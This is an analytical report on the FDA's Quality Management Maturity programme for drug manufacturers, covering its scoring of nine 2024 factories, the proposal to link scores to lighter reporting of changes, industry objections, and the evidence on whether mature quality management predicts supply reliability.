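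The committee voted on the idea of the ratings before FDA had finished a method of scoring. Michael Kopcha, who led FDA's pharmaceutical quality office, had told the members that they would hear no specific details of the ratings because FDA was "not there yet". In its briefing document for the meeting, FDA (2022) listed defining the ratings among the problems it still had to solve. The committee's industry representatives had no vote.

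Industry was less united. Jaworski and Eaton, in *Industry Remains Divided on Quality Management Maturity Proposal*, an article for the Parenteral Drug Association, reported worries that assessments would be subjective and vary with the assessor. They thought it would be extremely difficult to produce a reliable score without training and certifying the assessors. Some also feared that unscrupulous companies would win high ratings with incomplete or fraudulent information.

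### The five practice areas

FDA developed its own prototype from the pilots, the research literature and other organisations' methods. The August 2023 white paper sets out five practice areas. The table adapts the paper's contrasts between less and more mature factories, and the maintenance example comes from Twum (2026), *QMM as a Framework for Driving Operational Performance and Business Excellence*.

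| Practice area | A less mature factory | A more mature factory |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to quality | Sets quality goals that many staff have never heard of | Pays for its quality goals and makes sure staff know them |
| Business continuity | Services machines when the vendor's schedule says so | Uses its own breakdown records to decide when to service them |
| Advanced pharmaceutical quality system (PQS) | Fixes failures after they happen | Looks for likely failures and prevents them |
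| Technical excellence | Keeps data in separate systems and struggles to combine them | Combines data from many sources to improve its processes |
| Employee engagement and empowerment | Seldom asks for suggestions and may lose experienced people | Acts on suggestions, and staff report problems without fear |

FDA places change management in the Advanced PQS area, along with risk management, monitoring, and corrective and preventive action. Other areas also affect how a factory manages changes. For example, employee engagement affects whether a factory keeps its experienced people.

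Maturity is not supposed to depend on a factory's size, age or wealth. A rich company with the latest equipment can still score badly if the equipment doesn't suit its purpose or the staff don't control it properly.

### How an assessment works

To volunteer for FDA's 2024 programme, a factory needed a current inspection classification of NAI (no action indicated) or VAI (voluntary action indicated), at least one routine inspection in the past five years and a drug on the US market (*Voluntary Quality Management Maturity Prototype Assessment Protocol Evaluation Program*, 2024).

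1. FDA sends the factory a questionnaire that lists the topics, so that the managers know which experts to bring.
2. Three assessors question the staff for up to five days, either entirely on site or partly by video. In 2024 they did four assessments on site, four in the mixed format and one remotely.
3. The assessors compare the answers with the rubric. A factory gets full credit only if it can back up what it says, and the team settles any differences between assessors.
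4. The factory receives a report with a score for each practice area and the topics within it. For each area, the report also lists two or three strengths and two or three opportunities to improve.
5. FDA encourages the factory to choose at least one of those opportunities and make a plan. The two sides discuss the plan about three months later and the progress at about six months.

Each report contains 10 to 15 suggestions, and a factory can participate fully by acting on just one. This suits a voluntary programme that mainly gives advice. If FDA also used the scores to decide which factories qualify for lighter reporting, it would probably want to know what a factory had done about the other suggestions.

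Yambot (2024), in *An Update to CDER's Voluntary Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program*, expected the 2024 assessment teams to mix contractors with FDA staff, although Eglovitch (2026), in *QMM*, described the assessors as independent third parties. Since the second cohort, FDA has planned to use only CDER staff, with nobody from the office that inspects factories.

FDA keeps inspectors out of the maturity assessment so that staff can speak openly. It does not intend to use what assessors learn to judge CGMP compliance or support regulatory action. For example, an operator can admit that the factory's risk assessments are mostly copied from old ones without expecting the remark to appear on a Form 483.

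### One question from the rubric

Twum published one question, from the risk management part of the assessment: "How does the establishment use risk management to inform decision-making?" The table paraphrases the five levels and adds invented examples from Birch Manufacturing, the contractor that wants to blend its tablet powder longer and switch to a cheaper lubricant.

| Level | How the factory treats risk | What Birch might do |
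|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores it when making decisions | Switch lubricants because the new one costs less |
| 2 | Considers it inconsistently | Assess the new lubricant but not the longer blend, because production is behind schedule |
| 3 | Considers it systematically in commercial manufacturing | Assess every change to a drug on the market |
| 4 | Considers it systematically at every stage of a product's life | Do the same from early development until the drug's withdrawal |
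| 5 | Has optimised its risk-based decisions at every stage | Go back to old assessments, find out which were wrong and improve the method |

Lighter reporting applies mostly to drugs already on sale, so the step from level 2 to level 3 probably matters most here. It is also fairly easy to check, because an assessor can pick ten recent changes and see whether each has a risk assessment. The step from level 4 to level 5 is much harder to judge, because people may disagree about what "optimized" means.

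Birch could reach level 3 and still mistakenly rely on studies that used the old lubricant, because the question covers only whether staff consider risk. Assessors might find the mistake by asking how Birch uses its knowledge, but only if they happened to discuss that product.

FDA seems to have simplified this rubric. Yambot's version, from May 2024, ran from level 0 to level 4, and some levels combined several requirements. To reach level 3, a factory needed a systematic process at every stage of a product's life, risk reviews at sensible intervals and attention to the effect on patients. Assessors would have had to guess how to score a factory that met only two of the three. The version Twum showed avoids this problem and is easier to apply consistently, but it no longer mentions two things that matter, the effect on patients and how often staff review risks.

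### The scores of nine factories

FDA assessed nine factories between June and December 2024. They included makers of generic and brand-name drugs and a contract testing laboratory. Harouaka (2025), in *CDER's Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program*, presented their scores without naming them:

| Site | Advanced PQS | Technical excellence | Business continuity | Management commitment | Employee engagement |
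|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| B | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| C | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| D | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| E | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| F | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| G | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| H | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| I | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Employee engagement has the highest average, 4.1, and advanced PQS and technical excellence have the lowest, at 3.6 each. In April 2026 Twum added scores for 12 of the topics, or elements, in these areas. Quality risk management had the lowest average of the 12, at 3.3. This is a little worrying for anyone who wants lighter reporting of changes, because a company that makes a change without prior approval relies on its own assessment of the risk.

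All nine sites had an acceptable inspection classification when they applied, but their scores for Advanced PQS ranged from 2.2 to 4.7. If the scores are roughly right, there are large differences between factories that the classifications don't show, as FDA has long suspected.

Sites that scored well in one area also tended to score well in the others. E and F did well in every area, while A and G did badly in nearly all of them. Good management may well improve everything a factory does, but the same three people scored all five areas, and a good early impression may have made them more generous later. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

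### What a pass mark would do

FDA has not set any score that earns lighter reporting. The 2024 results can still show how a pass mark might work. The natural choice would be the score for Advanced PQS, the area that includes change management. Twum gave scores for two elements of that area:

| Site | Advanced PQS | Quality risk management | Continual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
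| B | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| C | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| D | 3.7 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| E | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| F | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| G | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| H | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| I | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

With a pass mark of 4.0 for the whole area, sites B, E and F would qualify for relief. Lowering the mark to 3.5 would more than double that number, to seven of the nine sites, and exclude only A and G.

Site B shows how an average can hide a low score. Its 4.2 combines a perfect 5.0 for continual improvement with 3.3 for quality risk management. (All the area scores match a simple average of their two elements, allowing for rounding.) A factory with that profile may make many changes to improve but assess their risks less thoroughly. B may still be competent, since level 3 on Twum's sample question already means that a factory considers risk systematically in commercial manufacturing. But the 3.3 would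 be more relevant than the 5.0 if FDA were deciding whether to stop reviewing B's changes in advance.

If FDA instead applied the pass mark to quality risk management alone, only E and F would qualify, whether the mark was 4.0 or 3.5. Choosing what to measure would therefore matter at least as much as choosing the pass mark. FDA could also require a minimum score in each element, so that an excellent score in one could not offset a mediocre score in another.

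Even that would not test change management directly, because FDA has not published a separate score for it. Assessors may have counted it under risk management, continual improvement or both. B's scores don't show whether its staff follow their change procedures, tell customers about changes or check the results afterwards. FDA could score those things separately, but it would need questions that overlap less than those in the pilots.

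A pass mark would also fail to cover the applicant. If Birch scored 4.7, Alder Pharma, which holds the approval for Birch's tablet, would still choose how to report each change without having been assessed. The score would not show that either company understood the tablet, because QMM assessments cover a factory's practices and not its individual products. A high QMM score could therefore help to show an effective PQS, but it would be weak evidence of product understanding, which is also expected under ICH Q10.

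Finally, small scoring errors could decide which sites passed. Four of the seven sites that would qualify at 3.5 scored between 3.5 and 3.7. If the assessors were 0.3 points too generous, all four should have scored below 3.5. Disagreements of that size would not be surprising, since assessors in the US pilot had to reconcile their scores only if they differed by more than 15 per cent. If that meant 15 points on a 100-point scale with five equal levels, the threshold was three-quarters of a level.

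### Reasons to be cautious about the scores

#### The sites volunteered

The nine sites are about one in 500 of the drug factories in FDA's catalogue. FDA tried to choose a varied group, but it could choose only from factories that had applied, and it excluded any with an OAI classification. These results therefore don't show that a typical factory would score 3.6 for its quality system.

A factory that expected a low score, such as 1.5, would have had little to gain from joining and may have had good reasons to stay away. Mondaq's *FDA Announces Third Year of Voluntary Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Prototype Assessment* advised companies to consider whether a poor assessment might become public under freedom of information law or lead to closer FDA scrutiny. Sites A and G show, however, that not every volunteer was outstanding.

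#### The assessors may disagree

After the 2024 assessments, Twum reported that FDA needed to simplify some rubrics because assessors had scored them inconsistently. FDA monitored and resolved the differences but has not published how large they were. A final score of 4 could mean that all three assessors chose 4, or that they chose 3, 4 and 5 and compromised.

Agreement within a team is also an easier test than agreement between teams, because three people who heard the same interviews and discussed them together will probably give similar scores. A stronger test would be to send two teams to the same factory and compare their scores. That would take up two weeks of the factory's time, so FDA might prefer to have a second team score the first team's notes and documents. This would show whether different people apply the rubric in the same way, but not whether they would have asked the same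 questions.

#### Relief would change how factories behave

The 2024 volunteers had little reason to exaggerate, because they mostly stood to gain advice, and a factory that hides its weaknesses gets worse advice. If a high score also spared a company months of waiting for approval, its managers would rehearse their answers. Consultants could easily coach the staff, since FDA sends out the topics in advance and publishes the kind of practice it associates with each level.

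Some coaching would do good if factories adopted better practices so they could describe them. But the scores would become less informative if factories learned to describe practices they seldom used. Requiring documents and interviewing operators privately would help guard against this. The 2024 results can't show how well these safeguards would work when a company had a lot at stake.

#### Scores get old

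In 2023 Maguire and colleagues reported that FDA had not settled how long a rating should last. Site E earned its 4.7 in 2024, and if its owner or staff have changed since, that score could be a poor guide to how it handles changes now. A rating meant to guide buyers might reasonably last several years, but one that replaced prior review would need to expire sooner, or lapse whenever the factory's ownership or senior staff changed.

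### The second and third cohorts

Participants in 2024 found the assessment repetitive, so FDA shortened it, reworded some questions and updated the rubric before inviting a second cohort in April 2025. To let more factories apply, FDA also dropped the requirement for an inspection within the past five years, though a factory still needed to have had at least one routine inspection.

The second cohort's assessments ran from September 2025 to April 2026. In February 2026, FDA invited up to nine more volunteers to join a third cohort, with a deadline of 13 April. FDA's *CDER Quality Management Maturity* web page, updated after that deadline, lists no scores from either cohort. The only published scores from the prototype are therefore those of the nine factories from 2024, which come from a version of the assessment that FDA has since revised.

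FDA judged that the 2024 rubric had "effectively differentiated" the factories. The spread of scores supports this, but it shows only that assessors scored factories differently. To learn whether the scores predict performance, FDA would have to check whether high-scoring factories later had fewer recalls, shortages or bad inspections. Researchers outside the programme have linked similar practices to more reliable supply, but FDA has published no such check. In June 2026 Twum still said that mature practices *could* bring benefits such as fewer failed batches, and told manufacturers that an assessment cannot replace an inspection or drug testing.

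FDA could start with the 15 pilot sites, which now have more than four years of history since the pilot. But so few factories, scored by two different methods, would not prove much. If the second and third cohorts each fill nine places, the prototype will have covered 27 factories, though the questions will have changed along the way. For lighter reporting, the most useful outcome to track would be how often a factory's changes go wrong. FDA could ask each site, a year or two after its assessment, which changes it had to reverse or correct.

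## Why maturity scores do not yet earn lighter reporting

FDA once expected maturity scores to help it decide which companies could change their manufacturing with less oversight, but it has not used them that way. The four goals FDA has given for the quality management maturity (QMM) programme since August 2023 do not mention lighter reporting. A company that wants lighter reporting still goes through the separate assessment of its pharmaceutical quality system (PQS), which does not use the scores.

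### How the promise changed

FDA published its first white paper on the programme, *Quality Management Maturity: Essential for Stable U.S. Supply Chains of Quality Pharmaceuticals*, in April 2022. Two weeks later, FDA (2022) said in a bulletin to foreign colleagues that ratings could help manufacturers make changes after approval "with less regulatory oversight".

FDA sounded more certain by October, when it wrote in its briefing document for the advisory committee that ratings "would ease the process of regulating post-approval changes", and that this might be their most immediate benefit. Officials explained how at the November meeting, transcribed in FDA's *Pharmaceutical Science and Clinical Pharmacology Advisory Committee (PSCP) Meeting* (2022). Alex Viehmann called it imperative to use the maturity data alongside the existing PQS assessment. Lucinda Buhse added that a company already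 in the QMM programme could expect a good result in that assessment. She said FDA would benefit too, because it spends a lot of time approving supplements.

Two months later Maguire and colleagues wrote only that FDA "might grant regulatory flexibility" where it had more confidence in a factory's commitment to quality. In June 2023 FDA met a task force of the Parenteral Drug Association to find out why companies were hesitating to join. In one of its questions, which the association published, FDA called flexibility "one possible incentive" but said it did not apply to all types of manufacturer. FDA had also heard mixed views on whether fewer inspections would attract anyone.

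FDA was right that lighter reporting would not help everyone. Birch Manufacturing, the invented contractor, cannot file a supplement, so the time saved would go first to Alder Pharma and Birch's other customers. Companies sell some over-the-counter medicines under general rules, without an approved application, so changes to those medicines need no supplements. Contract factories and factories that make these medicines can both volunteer for a QMM assessment.

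The August 2023 white paper set out FDA's four goals for the programme: to foster a quality culture, recognise factories with advanced practices, suggest improvements and reduce risks to supply. FDA repeated them the next month in *Quality Management Maturity Program for Drug Manufacturing Establishments* (2023), a request for public comments, and they are still on the programme's web page. When FDA invited volunteers for its second cohort in 2025 and its third in 2026, it offered scores, suggestions and follow-up meetings. In October 2025 FDA's Djamila Harouaka still described the lasting solution to shortages as giving manufacturers an incentive to invest in maturity, but her slides did not name lighter reporting as an incentive. Eglovitch's account of Twum's April 2026 talk does not mention it either. None of these documents rules it out or explains why it no longer appears.

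In the slides *QMM, Quality Metrics, and ICH Q12*, FDA's policy director for drug quality linked easier changes to an effective PQS (Boam, 2022). She linked information about maturity to different benefits, namely better supplier relationships and better-targeted surveillance. She also suggested that easier changes would raise maturity, because companies could improve their processes more efficiently. If she is right, requiring maturity before allowing lighter reporting would deny it to some of the factories it would help most.

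The scores also add little under the present rules. FDA accepts a factory's PQS unless it knows of a problem, so a factory that scored 2.6 but has a clean record could pass as easily as one that scored 4.7. A high score would help a factory only if FDA offered more flexibility than it does now, or demanded more from factories without one.

### Separating the scores from enforcement

By law, drug companies must let FDA inspectors into their factories. In its 2023 white paper, FDA placed the voluntary QMM assessments outside that inspection authority and said they were not meant to support regulatory actions, so that both sides could speak openly.

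FDA had wanted from the start to keep the ratings separate from compliance. Eglovitch (2022), in *FDA proposes to rate pharmaceutical manufacturing facilities*, quoted the first white paper, which described ratings as "separate from determining compliance with regulatory standards". But FDA also hoped to use the ratings when it granted flexibility and chose which factories to inspect. In the briefing document for the advisory committee, the list of unfinished work includes how to separate the appraisals clearly from compliance and how to use the ratings to enable flexibility.

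The two aims conflict once lighter reporting depends on the score, although they are compatible on a narrow reading. "Regulatory action" usually means enforcement, such as a warning letter, whereas granting lighter reporting is a favour.

Suppose Birch's quality manager knows that staff often copy old risk assessments. If she admits this to the assessors, Birch will score 3.8, and if she evades the question, it will score 4.1. Under the present programme, evading the question gains Birch nothing and deprives it of some useful advice. If FDA granted lighter reporting at 4.0, the honest answer would add months of waiting for Alder over the years and might lose Birch the contract. Assessors get candid answers when a score has no consequences, and tying lighter reporting to the score would give it consequences.

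Repeat assessments would make this worse. Viehmann told the committee that FDA was considering whether incentives should weaken as an assessment aged. A factory that already had relief would then risk losing it each time the assessors came back.

FDA also keeps staff of its inspection office off the assessment teams, but this does not separate the assessors from the office that reviews a company's PQS when it asks for lighter reporting. That is the Office of Quality Surveillance, where Harouaka and Twum, who present the maturity programme in public, work. Nothing suggests that the office has misused what factories disclose. But if FDA linked maturity scores to lighter reporting, Birch would be disclosing its weaknesses to the same office that decides whether they matter.

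#### Ways to soften the conflict

PDA's task force recommended that the factory own its report and decide who sees it. Alder could then submit a good score with its request and leave out a bad one without penalty, because under the current procedure missing information should not count against a request. Birch would still be tempted to make its answers look better than they should, but an honest factory with a low score would be no worse off than one that had never volunteered. The assessors would probably have to come from outside FDA, because FDA's own staff have carried out the assessments since the second cohort and the agency already knows the bad scores.

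Another option is to hold two assessments, a private one for advice and a later one that counts. Birch could use the first to stop the copying and then apply for the second. The second assessment would take everyone another week, and FDA has been choosing at most nine factories per cohort.

Viehmann described a third model to the committee. US bank regulators rate each bank from 1 to 5 and show the rating only to its managers and board, but a bad rating can still stop a bank from growing or paying dividends. Banks cannot decline to be examined, however, so FDA could copy this model only by making its own assessments compulsory.

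Ordinary inspections offer a partial way around the problem, because FDA can use the mature practices inspectors note there when it decides how flexible to be. Oddly, this means a good practice may help a company get lighter reporting if an inspector happens to notice it, but not if three assessors spend a week measuring it.

### What industry told FDA

In September 2023, FDA asked the public what benefits and barriers they expected and whether the agency should publish the results. Manufacturers and their associations raised six main objections.

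#### Too little to gain

ISPE (2023) warned that manufacturers might avoid the programme without "concrete regulatory incentives". Its suggestions included faster review and less paperwork for changes after approval, fewer routine inspections, advance notice of the rest, and waivers of some preapproval inspections. Members of the industry who spoke to Jaworski and Eaton went further, proposing that one submission cover the same change at all of a company's factories, and that companies handle some changes within their own quality systems instead of reporting them.

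FDA has mostly replied by pointing to other benefits. In July 2025 it published a white paper on how investment in quality can reduce the cost of defects, waste and recalls, according to *Investment in quality management can reduce defects and recalls, FDA says* (Eglovitch, 2025). *CDER White Paper Promotes FDA's View of the Benefits of Investing* (Claud and Schwartz, 2025) described the white paper as a sales pitch to drug executives.

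The argument that mature quality systems save companies money seems to conflict with FDA's reason for starting the programme, which was that the market does not reward such systems. Both could be true if the savings are slow to arrive, or too small to cover the investment when a generic sells for pennies. In either case, a company under pressure this year has little reason to be persuaded.

#### Cost

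The Bulk Pharmaceuticals Task Force (BPTF) argued that FDA's QMM programme might push small firms out of the market, because large organisations could afford to do much more to raise their scores. It also doubted that FDA had the money to run the programme. Its comments appear in *Industry groups express misgivings on FDA's QMM program* (Eglovitch, 2023).

Before the comments came in, FDA had argued in its August 2023 white paper that QMM was not an additional burden, because most factories already had suitable practices and needed no new departments. The agency expects a factory to invest in proportion to its means. The argument is fair for the assessment itself, which took pilot sites about 100 hours, but less convincing for the improvements. Viehmann acknowledged to the advisory committee that extra stock and backup suppliers cost money, though he said the companies with the best practices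 did not always spend the most.

Walter Kraft, a committee member, asked whether FDA had thought about measuring the burden, which might leave fewer manufacturers in the market. Jennifer Maguire of FDA did not answer his question about measurement, but said that having several manufacturers was not the only protection against shortages, because a mature site could arrange its own backup suppliers.

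#### Duplication

Many companies already assess their own maturity or use an industry scheme. ISPE, which has run one since 2018, could not see what users of such schemes would gain from FDA's. It asked FDA to give factories credit for these schemes, though it has an interest in the answer because it owns one. FDA studied ISPE's scheme and others when it designed its own. FDA's best argument for a government version is that some purchasers were reluctant to rely on private ratings without its backing, as it reported in the 2022 briefing document.

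#### Public ratings

ISPE, BPTF and Moderna all opposed a rating system. Moderna said that people at FDA's meetings had confused a factory's rating with the quality of its medicines, and that patients might do the same. ISPE worried about legal liability and thought that ratings could cause shortages. For instance, if three factories each make a third of the supply and buyers stop buying from the one with the lowest rating, the other two must each raise their output by half to meet demand.

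In 2022 FDA defended publishing ratings, arguing that transparency often drives improvement and that recalls and factory problems already hurt share prices. It also said that ratings should not drive manufacturers out of the market, but did not explain how to prevent that. Since then it seems to have largely conceded. It has published the scores of the nine factories it assessed in 2024, but identifies them only by letter. This is close to the anonymous sharing of data among participants that ISPE said it could accept.

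#### The link to shortages

The Association for Accessible Medicines, which represents generic manufacturers, blamed shortages on unsustainable prices. It also considered FDA's case contradictory, because the agency justified the programme by citing shortages caused by quality problems, yet said that the assessments measured neither product quality nor CGMP compliance.

A factory can release good tablets today and still neglect a machine whose failure could stop production next year. Adam Fisher of FDA told the committee that the ratings concern how a site manages quality, which affects how reliably it supplies its drugs. Low prices may also be one reason why factories neglect their machines, so low prices and poor quality management can both explain shortages. ISPE asked for data that directly connect maturity with shortages.

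#### Better data

Some in industry doubted that interviews were the best way to measure reliability. Pink Sheet's *Quality Management Maturity Scheme Questioned As US FDA Seeks Testers* reported in early 2024 that companies were pointing to new ways of predicting reliability from data.

FDA distinguishes maturity from quality metrics, the figures that a factory collects about its own performance. Assessors ask why a factory chose its metrics and what it does with them. Before turning to maturity, FDA tried to collect the metrics themselves. It proposed compulsory reporting in 2015 but scaled the plan back to a voluntary one after strong opposition from industry, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) and PDA recount. Industry later complained that the replacement, which assessed maturity, did not rely on data enough.

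Data would make candour less of a problem, since a factory's rate of failed batches does not depend on how frankly its managers talk. But a company could still choose definitions that make its results look better, or leave out bad results. Jaworski and Eaton's contacts also feared that FDA would misread honestly reported figures.

### Other ways to reward a mature factory

If FDA does not offer lighter reporting, the people who buy medicines could supply the reward instead. In 2022 FDA hoped mainly that they would. Buhse told the committee that the programme's success depended on getting purchasers and insurers to support it.

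Drug makers also buy ingredients, and some in the pilot told FDA that scores would help them choose suppliers. One imagined spending less time on audits. But ISPE said that manufacturers did not want to share their own assessments with purchasers.

Hospitals have good reason to care, because a study by the purchasing company Vizient, cited by Buhse, put the labour cost of shortages to hospitals at $359 million. Yet buyers who do not already use supply ratings tend to assume that FDA's approval settles every question of quality, according to the agency's first white paper. At FDA's 2022 workshop, 99 per cent of more than 400 people polled agreed that buyers should consider a factory's maturity. In practice, hospital purchasing groups offer contracts that commit members to more reliable suppliers, but most hospitals either do not join or buy little through them, according to *Addressing Drug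 Shortages Through Quality Management Maturity and Supply Chain Reliability Programs* (Colvill, Roades and colleagues, 2023).

One problem is that FDA scores factories rather than the supply of the drugs that hospitals buy. A mature tablet factory is little help if its only ingredient supplier closes. Colvill and colleagues therefore proposed a second programme, run by an independent body, to rate the supply of each product. The ratings would depend mainly on factory maturity, but also on backup suppliers, spare capacity and stock. They wanted the government to tie Medicare payments, tax incentives, grants or loans to the ratings.

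They also advised FDA to begin with essential generic drugs at high risk of shortage, and to keep QMM voluntary. Low participation would be a sign that the rewards were too small. They thought lighter reporting of changes might suit some mature factories but treated this as secondary to preventing shortages. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, proposed its own manufacturer resiliency assessment.

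The table compares these ideas with what a factory gets from the 2026 programme.

| Possible reward | Who would have to provide it | Position in FDA's 2026 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on how to improve | FDA | Included, with two follow-up meetings |
| Lighter reporting of changes | FDA | Not offered |
| Fewer or shorter inspections | FDA | Not offered |
| Public recognition | FDA | Still a goal, but the notice describes no public rating or award |
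| Better prices or longer contracts | Hospitals and other buyers | No arrangement for buyers to see the scores |
| Extra federal payment | Medicare or Congress | Not offered |

Rewarding high scores with money from buyers or Medicare would also discourage candour. A large hospital contract could be worth far more to Birch than a shorter wait for Alder, so Birch's managers would have even more reason to rehearse their answers. Colvill and colleagues' product rating is partly protected against this, because an outsider can count backup suppliers and months of stock without relying on anyone's frankness. Lighter reporting depends most on how carefully staff think about the risks of a change, which is much harder to measure.

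## Whether mature quality management predicts fewer failures

Lighter reporting for factories with mature quality management makes sense only if their changes go wrong less often than those at other factories. Nobody appears to have published a study of this. Researchers have instead compared quality practices with on-time delivery, and inspection results with recalls and shortages. Their work gives some evidence that well-run factories supply medicines more reliably, but the links are weak or hard to interpret.

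### The survey of 208 factories

FDA's main evidence comes from a survey it paid for. *Benchmarking the Quality Practices of Global Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Fellows, Friedli and colleagues, 2022) compared how 208 drug factories managed quality with how well they performed. Five of the paper's 11 authors worked for FDA. The University of St. Gallen in Switzerland supplied the method, a shortened version of its own benchmarking of drug factories. Dun & Bradstreet, a business data company, recruited volunteers through partners in 52 countries. Each factory received a report comparing it with its peers, according to the Institute of Technology Management's *Launching Global Quality Benchmarking Study 2020*.

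Each factory rated itself from 1 to 5 on 18 practices. It also reported 13 measures of performance, which the researchers converted into percentiles among factories making similar products and grouped into four scores:

- **Delivery:** orders that reached customers on time, supplies that arrived on time, customer complaints, and whether the laboratory kept to its deadlines.
- **Quality:** rejected batches, recurring faults, failed test results that the laboratory later threw out, the time taken to close investigations, and the share of staff who work in quality.
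- **Maintenance:** unplanned repairs and the share of staff who do maintenance.
- **People:** accidents and sick leave.

Only five of the 18 practices had a statistically significant positive correlation with any of these scores, and in each case that score was delivery.

| Practice | Correlation with delivery | Correlation with quality | Average delivery score, weaker and stronger sites |
|---|---|---|---|
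| Using statistics to spot drift in a process | 0.22 | 0.14 | 41.2 and 51.4 |
| Formal risk management, with trained staff | 0.21 | 0.04 | 37.9 and 48.7 |
| Spare parts for machines that could hold up production | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40.9 and 50.3 |
| Checking that corrective and preventive actions work | 0.17 | 0.06 | 42.2 and 49.4 |
| Keeping workplaces orderly (a method called 5S) | 0.17 | 0.04 | 39.3 and 51.3 |

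Correlations of about 0.2 are weak. On standard statistical assumptions, if you picked two factories at random, the one with better risk management would also have the better delivery score about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

The practices look more useful in combination. The 29 per cent of factories that did well on at least four of the five averaged 54.7 for delivery, against 42.0 for the rest. But the researchers used the data to decide what counted as doing well. For spare parts only level 5 qualified, while for statistical monitoring level 3 was enough. Choosing the cutoffs that best separate the factories tends to make a difference look larger and more certain than it would in a new sample.

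The results in the quality column are more worrying for anyone who wants to ease reporting. No practice had a significant positive correlation with the quality score, which includes rejected batches and recurring faults, the survey's closest measures of a change gone wrong. This may be partly because the score also counts the share of staff who work in quality, and it isn't obvious whether a mature factory should have more of them or fewer.

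One of the 18 practices, having contractors and suppliers immediately tell the factory about every change they make, was close to change management. It had no significant positive correlation with any of the four scores. The researchers did not measure how often changes failed.

The factories supplied all the data, which could bias the results in either direction. Seventy-two per cent gave themselves a 4 or a 5 on risk management. When FDA's assessors scored nine volunteers in 2024, only two reached 4 on that topic. The scales differ, but many factories in the survey probably overrated themselves. If nearly all of them claim to be good, their scores hide real differences, and the true correlation may be stronger than 0.2. But a factory that overstates its practices may also overstate its delivery figures, which would create a correlation even if the two were unrelated.

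#### Correlation and cause

Fellows and colleagues warn that correlation does not imply causation, though they also write that the practices "drive" better delivery. They surveyed each factory only once, so they could not tell whether better practices came before better delivery. A profitable factory might be able to afford both a store of spare parts and enough staff to ship orders on time.

FDA could use a quality management score to select factories even if the practices it measures don't themselves prevent failures. For example, if well-run factories tend to keep spare parts, a full storeroom is a useful sign of a well-run factory. But it stops being useful once badly run factories fill their storerooms to qualify for lighter reporting. So FDA needs to know whether the practices prevent failures before it rewards factories for high scores.

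Earlier St. Gallen research has the same limitation. Maguire and colleagues report that factories with advanced practices tended to have more effective and efficient quality systems, and that high performers were more likely to have mature practices of every kind. They reasonably concluded that the research supports the *hypothesis* that maturity improves supply. FDA has since dropped that caution, and its web page on the programme states that mature practices make supply more reliable "by reducing the occurrence of quality-related failures".

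### The white paper on costs

FDA's pharmaceutical quality office argued in its July 2025 white paper, *Quality Management Initiatives in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, that investing in quality saves companies money. If the savings came from fewer defects, they would be indirect evidence that mature quality management prevents failures.

The office models a company's total cost with an equation, reproduced in The FDA Group's *The Economics of Quality*:

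TC = F + V + sQ − f(Q)F − g(Q)V

*F* and *V* are the company's ordinary fixed and variable costs, and *sQ* is what it spends on improving quality. The last two terms are the savings, where *f(Q)* and *g(Q)* are the shares of fixed and variable costs that the spending removes. A company minimizes its total cost by investing until the last dollar spent saves one dollar. Suppose a factory with costs of $100 million spends $2 million on quality and saves $5 million. Its total cost falls to $97 million. If it spends another $2 million and saves only $1 million more, the total rises to $98 million.

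The equation cannot show that quality pays, because the savings are one of its assumptions. The evidence for them includes three cases:

- A biopharmaceutical site of "intermediate" maturity worked on its culture and basic process discipline. It cut defects by more than half and waste by 75 per cent, and moved a quarter of its staff to other work.
- A company that was already performing well raised the productivity of its laboratories by 40 to 50 per cent. It used a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory, to schedule the work better.
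- During a surge in demand in the pandemic, a manufacturer fixed a problem with how tablets fed through its equipment and saved almost half a million dollars.

Only the first case provides much evidence about failures. It has no comparison group, and a factory that starts a big improvement programme after a bad year would probably have fewer defects the next year anyway. The white paper also features successes, so readers cannot tell how many similar projects achieved nothing. Claud and Schwartz objected that FDA relied on case studies and anecdotes instead of rigorous econometric analysis. They also noted that FDA admits its model omits the complexities of the drug market.

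The estimate of the public benefit is even less certain. The office calculated that a 30 per cent gain in manufacturing efficiency could create between $1 trillion and $12.3 trillion in social value if companies spent the savings on research into new treatments. Companies might well give the money to their shareholders instead.

When the paper came out, FDA (2025) said it "demonstrates" measurable returns. The agency's web page now describes investments that "have the potential to yield returns", which fits the evidence better.

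### What the shortage figures can show

FDA's case for maturity also rests on the share of drug shortages linked to quality or manufacturing problems: the federal task force's 62 per cent for 2013 to 2017 and FDA's own 42 per cent for 2022 to 2024. The newer number comes from a chart in Twum's April 2026 slides, which gives these reasons for new shortages:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Quality issues or manufacturing delays | 42% |
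| Increase in demand | 32% |
| Availability of the active ingredient | 10% |
| Natural disaster or public health emergency | 4% |
| Product discontinued | 4% |

These shares add up to 92 per cent. A note under the chart attributes the shortfall to rounding, but rounding five figures to whole numbers can shift the total by at most 2.5 points. A category is probably missing, or one of the figures is wrong. Even if all eight missing points belonged to quality problems, their share would be 50 per cent, still well below 62 per cent.

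The lower share does not prove that factories have improved. It would fall from 62 to 42 per cent if quality-related shortages stayed at 62 while rising demand for some drugs increased the total number of shortages from 100 to 148. The task force and FDA may also have sorted the causes differently. According to The FDA Group, FDA still attributed about two thirds of "supply chain challenges" to quality issues in the 2025 white paper.

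Neither percentage shows that immature management caused the shortages. A "manufacturing delay" can also happen at a mature factory, which may wait months for a machine. The percentages also cover only drugs that went short. Even if immature factories caused 62 per cent of shortages, they might also make up 62 per cent of all factories, in which case maturity would have made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to count the immature factories that kept supplying.

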